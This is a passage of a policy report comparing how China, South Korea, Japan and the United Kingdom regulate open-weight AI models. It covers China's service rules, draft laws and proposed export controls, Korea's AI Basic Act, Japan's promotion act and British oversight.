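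The measures don't apply to a company that develops AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot has to comply when it runs its Kimi chatbot in China, but uploading Kimi's weights doesn't by itself create a public service there. A startup that downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for Chinese users becomes the provider and takes on the duties, however small it is. If it calls a hosted model whose provider has already filed, it can often use a simpler local registration. The rules can therefore make it easier for a small Chinese company to launch with a hosted model than with free weights.

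A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the problem. It must also restrict or cut off users who break the law. In the hospital example, a Chinese company that caught a customer planning the attack on its own service would have to act, but a company that had only published the weights would have no duty under the measures to act on other people's copies.

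The service rules may still shape what developers publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political limits built into their weights at release. A user abroad who downloads such a model gets those limits too, although fine-tuning can weaken them.

China's revised Cybersecurity Law also has a new clause on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The clause supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it gives frontier developers no specific duties.

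### Official guidance and scholars' draft laws

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework discusses open-source risk, but it is non-binding guidance. Version 2.0, from September 2025, warned that flaws in an open-source base model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in this version, including rolling a model back to an earlier version, and logging and watermarking while a system operates. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can roll back or log only its own copies.

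A third version followed in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says China may introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably put stricter rules on more dangerous models.

Legal scholars in China have written several drafts of a general AI law, which foreign commentators sometimes mistake for government bills. The best known come from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another led by the China University of Political Science and Law. Both would reduce or remove liability for people who release AI free and open source, if they meet conditions such as managing compliance or clearly explaining the risks. AI Safety in China reports that an updated expert draft added protection for whistleblowers and widened ethics reviews. It also covers a third model law,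 written by a group at Nanjing University, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

None of these drafts protects developers today, but they suggest that Chinese legal scholars see open-source developers mainly as people who need protection from liability. The American ARCH Act takes the opposite approach and singles out published weights for five years of strict liability.

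### The export controls of October 2026

China's most important move on open models came on October 16, 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until November 15. The ministries had not announced a final list by early December.

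China's draft export controls would cover a large model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for capability. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, takes these figures from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would also restrict models trained on what China classifies as "important data", whatever their size, and ban exports of those trained on "core data".

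The parameter test covers models that the American compute threshold probably misses, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The ranking test is harder to plan for because a model's rank depends on what competitors release, whereas a developer can count its parameters before training starts. A small company that trained an unusually efficient model could also rank in the top ten, and these tests apply regardless of a developer's revenue.

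The draft treats a restricted model more or less strictly depending on how foreigners access it. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as reported by 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a programming interface, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the controls |
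| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As an installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says a company using an automatic licence can export more or less as soon as it files. A Chinese startup would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model privately at one foreign bank, but could get an automatic one to release the same model to everyone, including that bank. This would make no sense if the ministry only wanted to limit who has the technology, but it also wants to support an open-source ecosystem, and publishing a company's best model helps that goal in a way that a private sale doesn't.

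An automatic licence would give officials notice while the weights are still private, which the American review programme doesn't do for the open models it exempts. It would not be a safety test, because nothing in the ministry's explanation makes it depend on what an attacker could do with the model. The controls end once the weights are public, and the developer has no duty to track or recall copies.

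The bans could matter more to open-source developers than the licences. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to search for software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose coding model can do both. If officials applied the malicious-code entry to such models, publishing their weights would be illegal, because an automatic licence can't authorise a banned export. The ministry insists that the list is precise and limited, so the entry is more likely to cover tools built for that purpose, but the final text should make this explicit.

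### What Chinese developers must do now

The registration duty took effect with the notice and lasts until the ministries put the final list into force. An exporter must decide whether its technology is on the draft list, according to the ministry's questions and answers in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It must give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal.

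These questions suit a sale better than an open release, which has no known recipient, could reach any country and earns nothing directly. The notice doesn't mention publishing weights among the exports to register, but it does mention licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open licence permits such use by anyone who downloads the model.

The government seems to read the duty this way. The CCTV-linked account wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording is a little worrying for developers, because the notice only requires companies to register, while the post implies that they were given permission. If the duty does apply this way, Moonshot would have had to register K3.1 Pro, which is larger than K3, before publishing the weights in November.

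A foreign startup that already uses Qwen or Kimi can keep doing so, because the draft does not affect published models. The risk is that the next version is never released, so a startup that depends on regular improvements to a Chinese model should be able to switch to another model.

### Will China restrict open releases?

In July, before the export proposal, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

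Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, but he also demanded in the same speech that AI stay secure and controllable. Webster argues that the speech didn't settle the matter and that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two goals. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so it evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

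Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change this. A dissident who ran an uncensored model would still need to reach other people over closely monitored platforms, and running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. A joint US–UK assessment rated recent Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber ability, which may explain why officials haven't acted. If so, China will tolerate its open models only until they get good enough at hacking, and GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox suggest this may be soon. Concordia AI reported in August that the indices on its risk monitor had risen severalfold.

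The October draft fits Webster's account. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) sums up the approach as Beijing leaving the outflow open while making clear that it can close it. To close it, officials would only have to drop the automatic licence and review each release, without a new law or a shutdown duty. They can therefore tighten the system easily when a dangerous model appears, but a developer can't be sure today's rule will still apply when its model finishes training.

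### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. A company whose AI system took at least 10^26 operations to train must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's decree adds tests of how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said no model yet met all of them.

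The act has no exemption for open-source models, and it doesn't specify how much monitoring a developer must do when its model runs on other people's computers. It also counts a system's cumulative training compute without specifying whose training counts, so a startup that fine-tuned another developer's very large model would face the same question as in California.

The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. Such an order could make a developer close its own service or take down a download page, but the act doesn't require the developer to be able to disable other people's copies.

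Small firms get priority in government support programmes but no exemption. They also benefit from low penalties, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes any. Foreign companies need a representative in South Korea only if their revenue or number of Korean users exceeds a certain level. A small foreign developer that only publishes weights may reach neither threshold, since people who run their own copies are not obviously users of its service.

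### Japan

Japan's AI promotion act, which took full effect in September 2025, requires much less. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies, but the act sets no fines.

Japan's act has no compute threshold and doesn't mention open weights or shutdown. A startup can therefore publish a model of any size there without filing a safety plan, although ordinary laws on negligence, privacy and copyright still apply. If the model later proved dangerous, the government could ask the developer for information and recommend withdrawing the download. The developer might well agree, because Japanese companies often follow nonbinding official advice.

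### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers have since said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. A hospital that buys an AI product has to satisfy the medical regulator, for example, while the developer that publishes the underlying model has no special duties.

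In May 2024 the UK and South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 20 companies. CSIS puts these among the lightest of the frameworks it compared. But the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the limits they have set, and that one promise would be demanding for an open-weight developer. No British authority can enforce it. Z.ai signed the commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

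The AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release, so it can test closed models only if their developers agree. It can test published weights without anyone's permission, including those of Chinese models whose developers have never dealt with the British government, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Its researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment that filtered information about biological threats out of training data. This research gives small developers methods and results that they couldn't afford to produce themselves.

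The UK government proposed a much tougher approach to AI models designed to create images of child sexual abuse. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a model. The offence applies to everyone who has a copy, so it doesn't depend on the original developer controlling the model. This approach works because these models have no legitimate use. Parliament could hardly make it a crime to possess a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a hospital, because the hospital's own security staff might be running it.
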